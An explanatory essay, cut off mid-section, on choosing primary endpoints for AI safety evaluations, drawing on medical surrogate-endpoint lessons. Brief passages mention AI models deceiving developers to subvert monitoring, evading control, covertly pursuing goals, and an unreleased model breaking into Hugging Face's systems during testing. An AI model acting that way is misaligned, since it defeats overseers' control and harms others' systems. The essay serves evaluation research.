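# Choosing primary endpoints for AI safety evaluations when mild and severe harms diverge

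## Endpoints, mild harm and severe harm

A primary endpoint is the one outcome, chosen in advance, that researchers use to judge the result of an evaluation. The term comes from clinical trials. Researchers testing a drug against heart attacks might choose the share of patients who have a heart attack within five years, then recruit enough patients to distinguish a real difference between the treated and untreated groups from chance. They may also record secondary endpoints, such as chest pain, days in hospital and side effects, but the trial may be too small to draw firm conclusions about them. Choosing the primary endpoint in advance also keeps researchers from looking through twenty results afterwards and reporting the one that came out well.

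AI developers and outside testers face the same choice when they evaluate the safety of a language model. They typically send the model hundreds or thousands of test prompts, many of them requests it should refuse, and grade each response against a written policy. The headline figure is often the violation rate, which is the share of test prompts or runs in which the model breaks the policy, regardless of severity. A cruel joke about a colleague and workable instructions for a nerve agent each count as one violation. Most failures caught this way are mild harms, meaning that a single occurrence does little or reversible damage. A severe harm is a failure that does grave or irreversible damage even if it happens only once, and the threshold for it varies by field.

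People usually use an evaluation's result to decide whether to release a model, hold it back, or add safeguards first. The decision-relevant outcome is the harm whose rate, if known, would change that decision. Often nobody can count that harm in time, so evaluators use a surrogate endpoint, a measure that replaces the decision-relevant outcome because it is quicker, cheaper or more frequent. Many drug trials, for example, measure blood pressure instead of deaths from heart disease, because there is strong evidence that high blood pressure contributes to those deaths. Without such evidence, a surrogate can mislead badly. In one case, heart drugs improved a test result but increased deaths. A violation rate is a surrogate whenever someone uses it to make a decision about severe harm, even if nobody has checked that the two are related.

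Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that fixed sets of test questions are poorly suited to showing how AI systems behave in real use. Developers nonetheless include them in their criteria for deployment, and public bodies use them in procurement and policy. Part of the problem is deciding what to measure. The car industry focused first on driver error, then on how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and in Europe it later added the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. For AI, Weidinger and colleagues use the example of misinformation. Testers can check factual accuracy from a model's output alone, but they need studies of people to learn whether anyone believes a falsehood, and studies of the wider system to learn how far it spreads. Accuracy is the easiest of these to measure but the least direct measure of harm.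 They cite figures showing that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system.

### What release decisions turn on

The rules that lawmakers and AI companies have set for releasing models concern very large harms. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it reviews its assessments of catastrophic risk when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. AGORA's archived text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes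 more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

The number 50 is a legislative choice. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, with the same billion-dollar figure. The act also does not specify how probable a catastrophe must be before a company should hold a model back. Companies define their own thresholds and explain them.

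The act also treats a lesser event as a surrogate for a greater one. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth can occur without harming anyone. It covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test built to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

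OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, sets a far higher bar. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research) and sets two capability thresholds in each. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the law, uses figures close to California's. It covers incidents that cause more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses, but doesn't count the serious injuries that SB 53 includes. The financial thresholds in OpenAI's two frameworks differ by more than a hundredfold.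 When it published the second framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

The higher of the two thresholds may soon change. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the framework no longer fits the systems the company is building. Two events prompted the rewrite. An unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, and another model, Astra, looked likely to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September OpenAI still used the existing framework in *Path to Astra* to designate Astra as its first Critical model, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across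 many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* named the "safety case", a structured argument from evidence about risk, as the company's long-term aim and said that the company was working on a framework to codify the practice.

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Six outside reviewers spent three months on the argument and reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that it neither defines "severe harm" nor justifies leaving out lesser harms. They quote other DeepMind work that describes severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and calls the question of which harms qualify "the purview of society".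 This position has some merit, since a private company has no special standing to decide how many deaths are tolerable. But the reviewers could not assess the safety claim without knowing which harms it ruled out, so they had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

These differences affect how real events are classified. The same reviewers discuss two software accidents that involved no AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a bad code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. By the dollar figures alone, the CrowdStrike accident would exceed the billion-dollar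 threshold but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's, and the Knight Capital accident would meet neither.

Developers can't observe a harm such as fifty deaths in a pre-release test, so for every one of these thresholds they have to measure something else. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability is that evaluations exist which "closely track the potential for the severe harm", and its Frontier Governance Framework describes its pre-deployment tests as measuring "proxies". The framework adds that a poor result can help to rule out a dangerous capability, but a strong one does not establish that the model has crossed the threshold. These tests measure what a model can do, whereas a violation rate measures how often it misbehaves, so developers need a separate argument for using a violation rate in the same decision.

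### Two models, two verdicts

Suppose two models answer the same mix of requests and fail at the invented rates below. A severe failure here means grave damage to one person, which is far below the legal thresholds. No model could plausibly cross those thresholds ten times in a million requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild failures per million requests | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Severe failures per million requests | 10 | 50 |
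| Violation rate | 2.001% | 0.505% |
| Expected mild failures in a 1,000-prompt test | 20 | 5 |
| Expected severe failures in a 1,000-prompt test | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the test shows no severe failure | 99.0% | 95.1% |

B's violation rate is about a quarter of A's, but B produces five times as many severe failures. Choosing B over A means accepting 40 more severe failures per million requests in return for 15,000 fewer mild ones. Whether B is safer depends on the severity weight *w*, the number of mild events judged as bad as one severe event. Total harm per million requests is 20,000 + 10*w* for A and 5,000 + 50*w* for B. The two are equal at *w* = 375 (15,000 / 40), and above that A is the safer model. Many benchmarks use a plain violation rate, which amounts to setting *w* at 1.

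Whether a weight of 375 is high depends on the failures. If the mild ones are swear words and the severe ones are lost limbs, hardly anybody would choose B. If each mild failure wastes $100 of a user's time and each severe one costs a user $20,000 in savings, the weight is only 200 and B is better. Evaluators who report a single unweighted rate are implicitly counting mild and severe failures equally.

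A test of 1,000 prompts will not reveal the problem. In about 94 of every 100 such tests, neither model produces a severe failure, and in more than 99 of 100, B has fewer total violations. Repeating the test would give the same ranking and make people more confident in it. But at 100 million requests a day, A would produce about 1,000 severe failures daily and B about 5,000.

### The rule of three

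A test with no severe failures can still be used to estimate an upper bound on their rate. If the true rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is conventionally the rate at which this chance is 5%, so we set (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is known as the rule of three, under which no events in *n* trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the rate.

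After 1,000 clean prompts, the bound is therefore 0.3%, or 3,000 severe failures per million requests, which is 60 times B's true rate and 300 times A's. Lowering the bound to B's rate of 50 per million takes 60,000 clean prompts, and lowering it to A's rate of 10 per million takes 300,000. These figures hold only if the test prompts resemble real requests, but safety testers usually pick prompts to provoke failures.

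Telling two models apart is harder still. By the usual sample-size formula, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between A and B, at the 5% significance level, needs about 860 prompts per model if the endpoint is the violation rate and about 294,000 if it is the severe-failure rate. This is the main reason evaluators count frequent harms, and it is a good one, because a test of affordable size can't reliably separate two models on an endpoint that almost never occurs. Weidinger and colleagues report that a single run of HELM, a broad suite of benchmarks from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. Queries have become much cheaper since, but few evaluators could run 294,000 repetitions of a task that takes a software agent hours.

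Medicine has the same limitation and relies partly on surveillance after release. Reports to a United States database of adverse events helped reveal myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, and health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. With AI, waiting for reports is tolerable when early cases are few and damage is limited, but it is a poor plan when the first incident could kill fifty people.

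### Four ways mild and severe rates can relate

Counting mild failures is sound if they predict severe ones. Suppose the developer of model A halves its mild failures, from 20,000 to 10,000 per million. The effect on its ten severe failures depends on what causes each kind.

Mild and severe failures may have a shared cause. A model that loses track of its instructions in long conversations will mostly break formatting rules, but it will occasionally forget a patient's allergy. Fixing this would lower both rates, the severe one to about five per million. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case made a similar point when they warned that mundane unreliability could cause severe harm. CrowdStrike's faulty update, for example, was an ordinary error that did great damage because the software was so widely used. Where the cause is shared, the mild count is the better endpoint because it measures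 the same defect with thousands of times more data. However, a single shared cause cannot explain the difference between A and B. A has 2,000 mild failures for each severe one. At that ratio, B would have 2.5 severe failures per million, but it has 50.

If mild and severe failures have separate causes, reducing the mild ones leaves all ten severe ones in place. The mild failures might come from a careless tone, for example, and the severe ones from detailed knowledge of toxins that a determined user can extract. Improving the tone would still be worthwhile, but it would not be evidence that users were less able to extract that knowledge.

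A trade-off is worse, because the fix for mild harm causes severe harm. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse every question that mentions medicines. This removes thousands of clumsy answers, but the model also stops telling people who have taken an overdose to go to hospital. Severe failures rise above ten while the violation rate improves, so an evaluator who watches only that rate will recommend more of this training.

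The remaining possibility is that mild and severe failures are linked only until someone acts on the mild measure. Suppose the ratio of mild to severe failures has held steady at 2,000 to one across dozens of models, none of them tuned to a particular test. A developer then trains model A on prompts like those in the test, or blocks the phrases that its graders look for. Mild failures drop to 10,000 but severe ones stay at ten, because the change removed the symptom without fixing the defect. The steady ratio was an individual-level association, meaning that models that scored worse on the surrogate also did worse on the severe outcome. The developer needed an intervention-level association, in which interventions that improve the surrogate also improve the severe outcome. Medical statisticians call this trial-level association because they look for it by comparing the results of many trials.

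Data on existing models cannot show whether mild and severe harms share a cause or whether their correlation would disappear when developers try to reduce mild harm, since both would produce the same data. To find out, researchers need to deliberately lower the rate of mild harm and then count severe failures, in samples large enough to contain some.

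## Heart drugs that improved a test result and raised deaths

In the late 1980s, cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, a frequent and mostly mild event, and then counted deaths. These beats start too early in the heart's lower chambers. Many patients don't notice them, but heart attack survivors who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's official registry entry, explains why extra heartbeats looked like a good target. Between 8% and 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within a year, and about half of those deaths were sudden, presumably because the heart's rhythm failed. If extra beats started that failure, a drug that suppressed them should save lives. Doctors were already prescribing such drugs on this reasoning, although the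 Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* notes that nobody had verified that they prevented sudden death.

Earlier evidence that steadying the heart's rhythm prevented deaths was weak. Beta-blockers had reduced deaths, but they have several other effects that could explain the reduction. Trials of other rhythm drugs had found no significant benefit, but most were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute therefore ran a pilot study of 500 patients from 1982 to 1986. It showed that doctors could recruit patients and adjust their doses, and that patients would keep taking the drugs. The pilot was too small to show any effect on deaths, so the institute paid for a full trial.

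### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Twenty-seven clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, with a target of 4,400. Patients qualified if they had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable recorder, and had mild symptoms or none. Before the randomised part of the trial, doctors gave them one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) and adjusted the dose. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this first phase, and the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). The investigators randomly assigned only these patients to the active drug or a placebo.

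This selection gave the theory its best chance, since everyone in the drug group had already shown the improvement doctors were looking for. If the primary endpoint had been suppression of extra beats, the drugs would have passed before the randomised comparison began. The investigators instead chose sudden cardiac death, with deaths from any cause as a secondary endpoint. *Preliminary report* (1989) presented the first results, after an average of ten months of follow-up.

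| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

Patients on the two drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. They kept testing moricizine and, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), changed the entry rules to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmia. In August 1991 they stopped that part early, again because of excess deaths.

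In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Fainting, angina, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. A cardiologist watching only these less severe events would have seen no warning, and a composite endpoint, which counts any of several outcomes as one event, would have diluted the difference in deaths.

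The investigators could not say how the drugs killed people. A later review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes the deaths to scarred heart muscle and muscle still short of blood, at a time when few patients had their arteries reopened or bypassed. Another, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, accepts the official warning that followed for heart attack survivors with weakened hearts, but argues that doctors wrongly extended it to people with quite different heart conditions. The trial showed that suppressing extra beats with these drugs was a bad guide to survival in these patients, but it could not show that this was true of every drug and every patient.

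### Prentice's criteria

In the same year as the first results, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Colleagues had described surrogates as measures that correlate well with the outcome of interest. Under Prentice's stricter definition, a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome.

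To make this usable, Prentice turned it into conditions on rates. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the history of the surrogate up to time *t*, and λ the rate at which patients who have so far escaped the true outcome suffer it at time *t*. The main condition is

λ(*t* | *S*, *Z*) = λ(*t* | *S*)

In words, once we know a patient's surrogate history, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't improve our estimate of the risk. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, so λ(*t* | *S*) must differ from λ(*t*). Prentice added that the treatment's effects on the surrogate must not cancel out and leave average risk unchanged.

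Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, lays the criteria out as four tests on trial data:

1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

Extra heartbeats pass the first three tests because the drugs raised the death rate and suppressed the beats, and the beats predicted sudden death. They fail the fourth because the drugs did not affect survival only through the extra beats. If they had, patients whose beats were suppressed would have died no more often than the others.

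One of Prentice's examples shows how hard the fourth test is to satisfy. Researchers wanted to judge breast cancer screening by the number of advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. For this to work, "advanced" has to be defined broadly enough that cancers outside the category almost never kill, but narrowly enough that a woman with an advanced cancer has the same risk of death whether or not she was screened. Widening the category makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder. Anyone deciding how bad a model's failure must be to count in a safety test faces a similar problem.

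Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a fair surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking records could be a surrogate for lung cancer in a comparison of educational programmes to prevent it, but not in a trial of preventive pills. Similarly, a violation rate that tracked severe harm under one kind of safety training might not track it under another.

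In practice few surrogates can pass. Treatments rarely act through only one route, and a trial that finds no remaining effect may be too small to detect one. Statisticians tried to soften the all-or-nothing test by estimating the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains. If β is the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome and β_S is the part left after adjusting for the surrogate, the proportion explained is (β − β_S)/β. Molenberghs applies this to a trial of interferon in 190 patients with macular degeneration, an eye disease. The surrogate was eyesight at six months and the true outcome was eyesight at one year. The estimate was 0.65, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.22 to 1.51, so it included values below zero and above one and was too wide to support a decision.

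### Strong in patients, absent across trials

Statisticians therefore began to measure a surrogate's association with deaths separately among patients (the individual level) and across treatments (the intervention level). The association can be strong among patients even when there is none across treatments.

Suppose half of all patients are robust and half are frail. Robust patients have a 5% risk of death and a normal blood reading 80% of the time. Frail patients have a 25% risk of death and a normal reading 20% of the time. Among 1,000 untreated patients, 9% of the 500 with a normal reading die, and 21% of the 500 with an abnormal reading die. Four drugs each go through a trial with 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated patients. All four turn some abnormal readings normal without making anyone less frail, and all but the second also affect deaths in a way unrelated to the reading.

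| | Extra patients with a normal reading | Change in deaths | Death rate on the drug, normal reading | Death rate on the drug, abnormal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | +100 | −15 | 10% | 19% |
| Drug 2 | +200 | 0 | 12% | 21% |
| Drug 3 | +300 | +45 | 18% | 27% |
| Drug 4 | +400 | −30 | 11% | 17% |

In every trial, patients with a normal reading were much less likely to die, so a doctor could sensibly use the reading to decide whom to watch closely. But the best-fitting straight line through the four drugs' results is flat, so a drug's effect on the reading does not help predict its effect on deaths. A regulator who ranked the drugs by their readings would prefer Drug 3 to Drug 1, although Drug 3 results in 60 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

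Cancer researchers have found this pattern in real data. Some women with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery, and if the surgeon then finds no tumour left, the result is called a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a pooled analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients. Women with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse and similar events than women without one (a ratio of 0.44). But across the trials, a treatment's effect on complete responses accounted for only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 25%.

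Some oncologists objected that 12 trials are few, that the treatments differed greatly, and that the analysis mixed several types of breast cancer. These objections are fair, and a better set of trials might find a stronger relationship. Some also argued that the strong association among patients was enough to justify the surrogate, but that association would look the same whether or not the surrogate worked for comparing treatments.

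### Estimating the association across trials

One randomised trial gives only one estimate of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and one of its effect on the true outcome. Molenberghs points out that estimating the relationship between these effects from one trial amounts to drawing a line from the origin through one point. Researchers therefore pool many trials. For each trial *i*, they estimate α_i, the effect on the surrogate, and β_i, the effect on the true outcome. They then fit a line that predicts β_i from α_i. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β_i that the line accounts for, from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction).

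Predictions from a surrogate with a high R² can still be quite uncertain. Even with unlimited data, the variance of the prediction error is (1 − R²) times the variance of β, so typical errors are 39% as large as they would be without the surrogate when R² is 0.85, and 73% as large when R² is 0.46.

No value of R² is obviously high enough, so Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed a more practical measure in *Surrogate threshold effect*. The measure is the smallest improvement in the surrogate that lets researchers predict some benefit on the true outcome. They find it by drawing a 95% prediction band around the fitted line and locating the point where the band no longer includes zero benefit.

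Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, worked this out for ten trials with 10,255 patients who had early colorectal cancer. The surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, and the true outcome was overall survival. They expressed each effect as a hazard ratio, the rate of events in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group. The fitted line was

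log HR(survival) = 0.02 + 0.97 × log HR(disease-free survival)

A new drug with a hazard ratio of 0.80 on the surrogate would have a predicted ratio of about 0.82 on survival. The surrogate threshold effect was 0.93, so a drug has to cut relapses and deaths by at least 7% to support a prediction that it lengthens life. Because a new trial measures this effect imprecisely, the whole confidence interval for its surrogate hazard ratio should lie below 0.93.

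The same analysis covered ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, where the surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until the disease worsens or the patient dies. The correlation between the two treatment effects was 0.99, and the threshold was 0.86. Much of this result came from one trial of 150 patients that showed very large benefits. Without it, the correlation dropped to 0.74 and the threshold to 0.77, so a drug would have to slow the disease considerably more to meet it. The researchers found nothing wrong with that trial and kept it in the analysis.

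An early estimate from ten trials with 1,744 patients put the surrogate's trial-level R² at 0.98, but a later meta-analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients put it at 0.46. One likely reason, mentioned in a 2022 review by Buyse and colleagues, is that later patients had more effective treatments available after their cancer worsened, so the time until it worsened predicted less reliably how long they would live.

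To validate a violation rate this way, AI researchers would need to measure how each of several training changes or safeguards affects both violations and severe failures.

### How a surrogate fails

In a 1996 article, the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets drew causal diagrams of the ways a surrogate can fail. DeMets reproduces them in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*. In the best case, the disease leads to the surrogate, the surrogate leads to the true outcome, and the treatment acts only on the surrogate, so everything the treatment does for the patient passes through what researchers measure.

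A surrogate can instead lie off the causal path. The disease causes both the surrogate and the death, as frailty did in the invented example, so a drug that changes the surrogate does not affect the cause of death. The disease may also lead to the outcome through several paths, while the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate. The surrogate then improves fully, but the patient gets only part of the expected benefit.

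Relying on a surrogate can also lead researchers to reject a good treatment, because some treatments work in ways the surrogate doesn't measure. Molenberghs cites a trial of gamma interferon in chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder. The drug had no effect on two laboratory measures of how well blood cells kill bacteria, yet patients who took it had only a third as many serious recurrent infections.

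In the remaining diagram, the treatment affects the outcome in ways that have nothing to do with the disease. Encainide and flecainide seem to fit this diagram. If extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would not have changed the death rate, and the two groups would have died at the same rate. The excess deaths mean that the drugs themselves did harm.

Buyse and colleagues also point out that even a perfect surrogate can appear to fail if doctors act on it. A surgeon who finds remaining tumour may prescribe stronger drugs, and if those drugs work, patients on the weaker initial treatment may live as long as the others. The same could happen in AI if a developer added safeguards only to models with high violation rates. Those models might then cause no more severe harm than others, and the violation rate would look worthless even though it had been a correct guide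 to which models needed safeguards.

### Torcetrapib

Torcetrapib was a second disappointment for cardiologists trying to treat cholesterol. People with more HDL, often called good cholesterol, tend to have fewer heart attacks, so the drug looked promising because it raised HDL far more than lifestyle changes do. It also lowered LDL, the harmful kind. The ILLUMINATE trial gave atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, to 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease, and half of them also received torcetrapib.

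*Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that HDL rose by 72%, from 49 to 83 milligrams per decilitre, in patients who took torcetrapib. Their LDL fell by about a quarter. But 6.2% of the torcetrapib group had a major cardiovascular event, against 5.0% of the comparison group, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010). Deaths from any cause were 1.2% against 0.8%, a hazard ratio of 1.58. The sponsors had planned an average follow-up of four and a half years, but the trial ended on 2 December 2006, after a median of 550 days, on the advice of its safety board.

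Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 millimetres of mercury, against 0.9 in the comparison group, which might explain the extra deaths. But the death rate was lower among patients whose pressure rose most (0.9%) than among those whose pressure rose little or not at all (1.5%). This comparison was not randomised and was made after the fact, so it doesn't rule out blood pressure as a cause. The drug also raised levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and the cause of the extra deaths remains uncertain.

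Related drugs help to distinguish the possible reasons torcetrapib failed. *Hyperalphalipoproteinemia and Beyond* reports that three of them, dalcetrapib, anacetrapib and evacetrapib, raised HDL without torcetrapib's side effects but failed to reduce cardiovascular risk. Anacetrapib did show a benefit in a later trial, but *The importance of LDL-C lowering in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease prevention* links that benefit to its effect on LDL. Together, the trials suggest that HDL is not on the causal path and that torcetrapib also caused separate harm. They also show that using several surrogates at once has limits, because torcetrapib improved LDL, a much better supported surrogate than HDL, and more patients still died.

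### Surrogates that held up

Blood pressure is the standard example of a successful surrogate. Regulators treat it as fully validated for stroke in trials of blood pressure drugs. Molenberghs quotes 1989 estimates that a trial that counts strokes needs about 25,000 patients and five years, while one that measures diastolic blood pressure needs 200 patients and one to two years. For heart attack treatments, the estimates were 4,000 patients followed for five years to count deaths, compared with 200 patients followed for 90 minutes to see whether a blocked artery had reopened. Smaller, shorter trials make surrogates appealing, but they are not evidence that a surrogate is valid.

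Some surrogates in cancer trials have also predicted survival well. Buyse and colleagues analysed eight trials, with 21,480 patients in total, of drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, a type with an excess of a growth protein. Among patients, disease-free survival had a correlation of 0.90 with overall survival. Across trials, the treatment effects on the two outcomes had an R² of 0.85 after one outlying trial was left out. It takes about 13 years for 20% of these patients to die and about six for 20% to relapse or die, so a trial that uses disease-free survival can finish in roughly half the time.

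Surrogates have a mixed record in cancer. Buyse and colleagues consider measures of relapse good surrogates after surgery for colon cancer, stomach cancer and melanoma, and spread of the disease a good surrogate in localised prostate cancer. In most advanced solid tumours, neither tumour shrinkage nor progression-free survival has predicted treatments' effects on survival well enough. Advanced ovarian cancer appears to be an exception, with a trial-level R² of 0.94 in Molenberghs's figures. Knowing that a surrogate works in some cancers is therefore not enough to tell whether to trust it in a given trial.

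### The debate over accelerated approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows for this uncertainty in its rules. In 1992, at the height of the AIDS epidemic, it created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm that patients benefit. People with fatal illnesses had good reason to accept the uncertainty, since a trial that measures deaths can finish too late for most of them.

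*Proxy Praxis* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank that favours faster drug development, makes the economic case for surrogate endpoints. Shorter trials cost less and leave a company more years of patent protection. The paper cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers, where the FDA relied on surrogates for 92% of approvals, with solid tumours, where it did so for 53%. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment, and the researchers estimated that bringing a drug to market a year sooner raised investment by 7% to 23%. Without surrogates, companies tend to neglect diseases that kill slowly.

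The same think tank concedes that the system has approved poor drugs. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, although several large trials had already shown that clearing them did not reliably slow mental decline. Three of the agency's advisers resigned, and the manufacturer later withdrew the drug. The FDA also approved bevacizumab for breast cancer based on progression-free survival, then revoked the approval when later studies found no effect on overall survival. Many cancer drugs stay on the market after their confirmatory trials fail to show longer survival.

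The think tank describes progression-free survival as highly predictive in advanced colorectal cancer, which fits the early estimate of 0.98 much better than the later one of 0.46. The disagreement matters because a surrogate that regulators accepted on old evidence can stay in use after the evidence has weakened. A 2024 review cited by the think tank examined 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. The reviewers found no published meta-analysis linking treatments' effects on the surrogate to their effects on patients for 22 of them. Only three of the other 15 had consistently strong associations.

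Agencies that decide whether to pay for drugs have asked for stronger evidence. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, quote British guidance that an association among patients is not enough, especially if it comes from a single trial. They recommend wider use of conditional approval and payment, with the drug later reassessed on outcomes that matter to patients. This is a sensible compromise when regulators can withdraw a drug and the harm in the meantime is tolerable, but it works only if someone completes the later trial and acts on a bad result.

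Validation can also be very slow. On 19 December 2025 the FDA qualified bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials, after an effort that began in 2013 and used existing data. Bone density is also on DeMets's list of surrogate failures, because an earlier treatment increased it and patients had more fractures. The qualification is based on treatments already tested, and a drug that works by a new mechanism could still increase bone density without reducing fractures.

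## Vaccine trials that counted mainly mild illness

Companies testing Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had to decide which cases to count. In slides for its outside advisers that October, the FDA said they could count infection with or without symptoms, Covid-19 of any severity, or a more severe form of the disease. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech chose symptomatic Covid-19 of any severity, as did Moderna. In both trials, a volunteer with a cough and a positive test counted as one case, and so did a volunteer who died of the disease. A cough is a real harm, but anyone who used the total to judge whether a vaccine would prevent deaths was using it as a surrogate for deaths.

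COVAX (2020), the international programme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, described a trade-off in deciding whether to count mild cases. Severe cases are rare, so a trial that counts only those needs more volunteers. But vaccines tend to prevent mild disease less well than severe disease, and a weaker effect takes more cases to detect. Janssen decided to count only moderate and severe cases, and Novavax planned to analyse its results both ways.

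### Cases in the Pfizer and Moderna trials

The table combines results from two briefing documents that the FDA wrote for its vaccine advisory committee, the *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document* and the *Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document*. Pfizer enrolled about 43,000 people and Moderna about 30,000, and each gave half of its participants a placebo. Pfizer counted cases from seven days after the second dose and Moderna from 14 days after. Efficacy is the percentage by which the vaccine lowered the rate of disease.

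| | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Symptomatic cases, vaccine v placebo | 8 v 162 | 11 v 185 |
| Efficacy against symptomatic disease (95% interval) | 95.0% (90.3 to 97.6) | 94.1% (89.3 to 96.8) |
| Severe cases, vaccine v placebo | 1 v 3 | 0 v 30 |
| Efficacy against severe disease (95% interval) | 66.4% (−124.8 to 96.3) | 100% (none given) |

Pfizer's four severe cases were too few to show whether the vaccine prevented severe disease. If it had no effect, each case would be equally likely in either group, and a split at least this favourable would occur by chance in 5 of every 16 trials. Counting from the first dose, there was one severe case in the vaccine group and nine in the placebo group, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. The FDA concluded that this suggested protection, but the interval for efficacy still ran from 20.1% to 99.7%.

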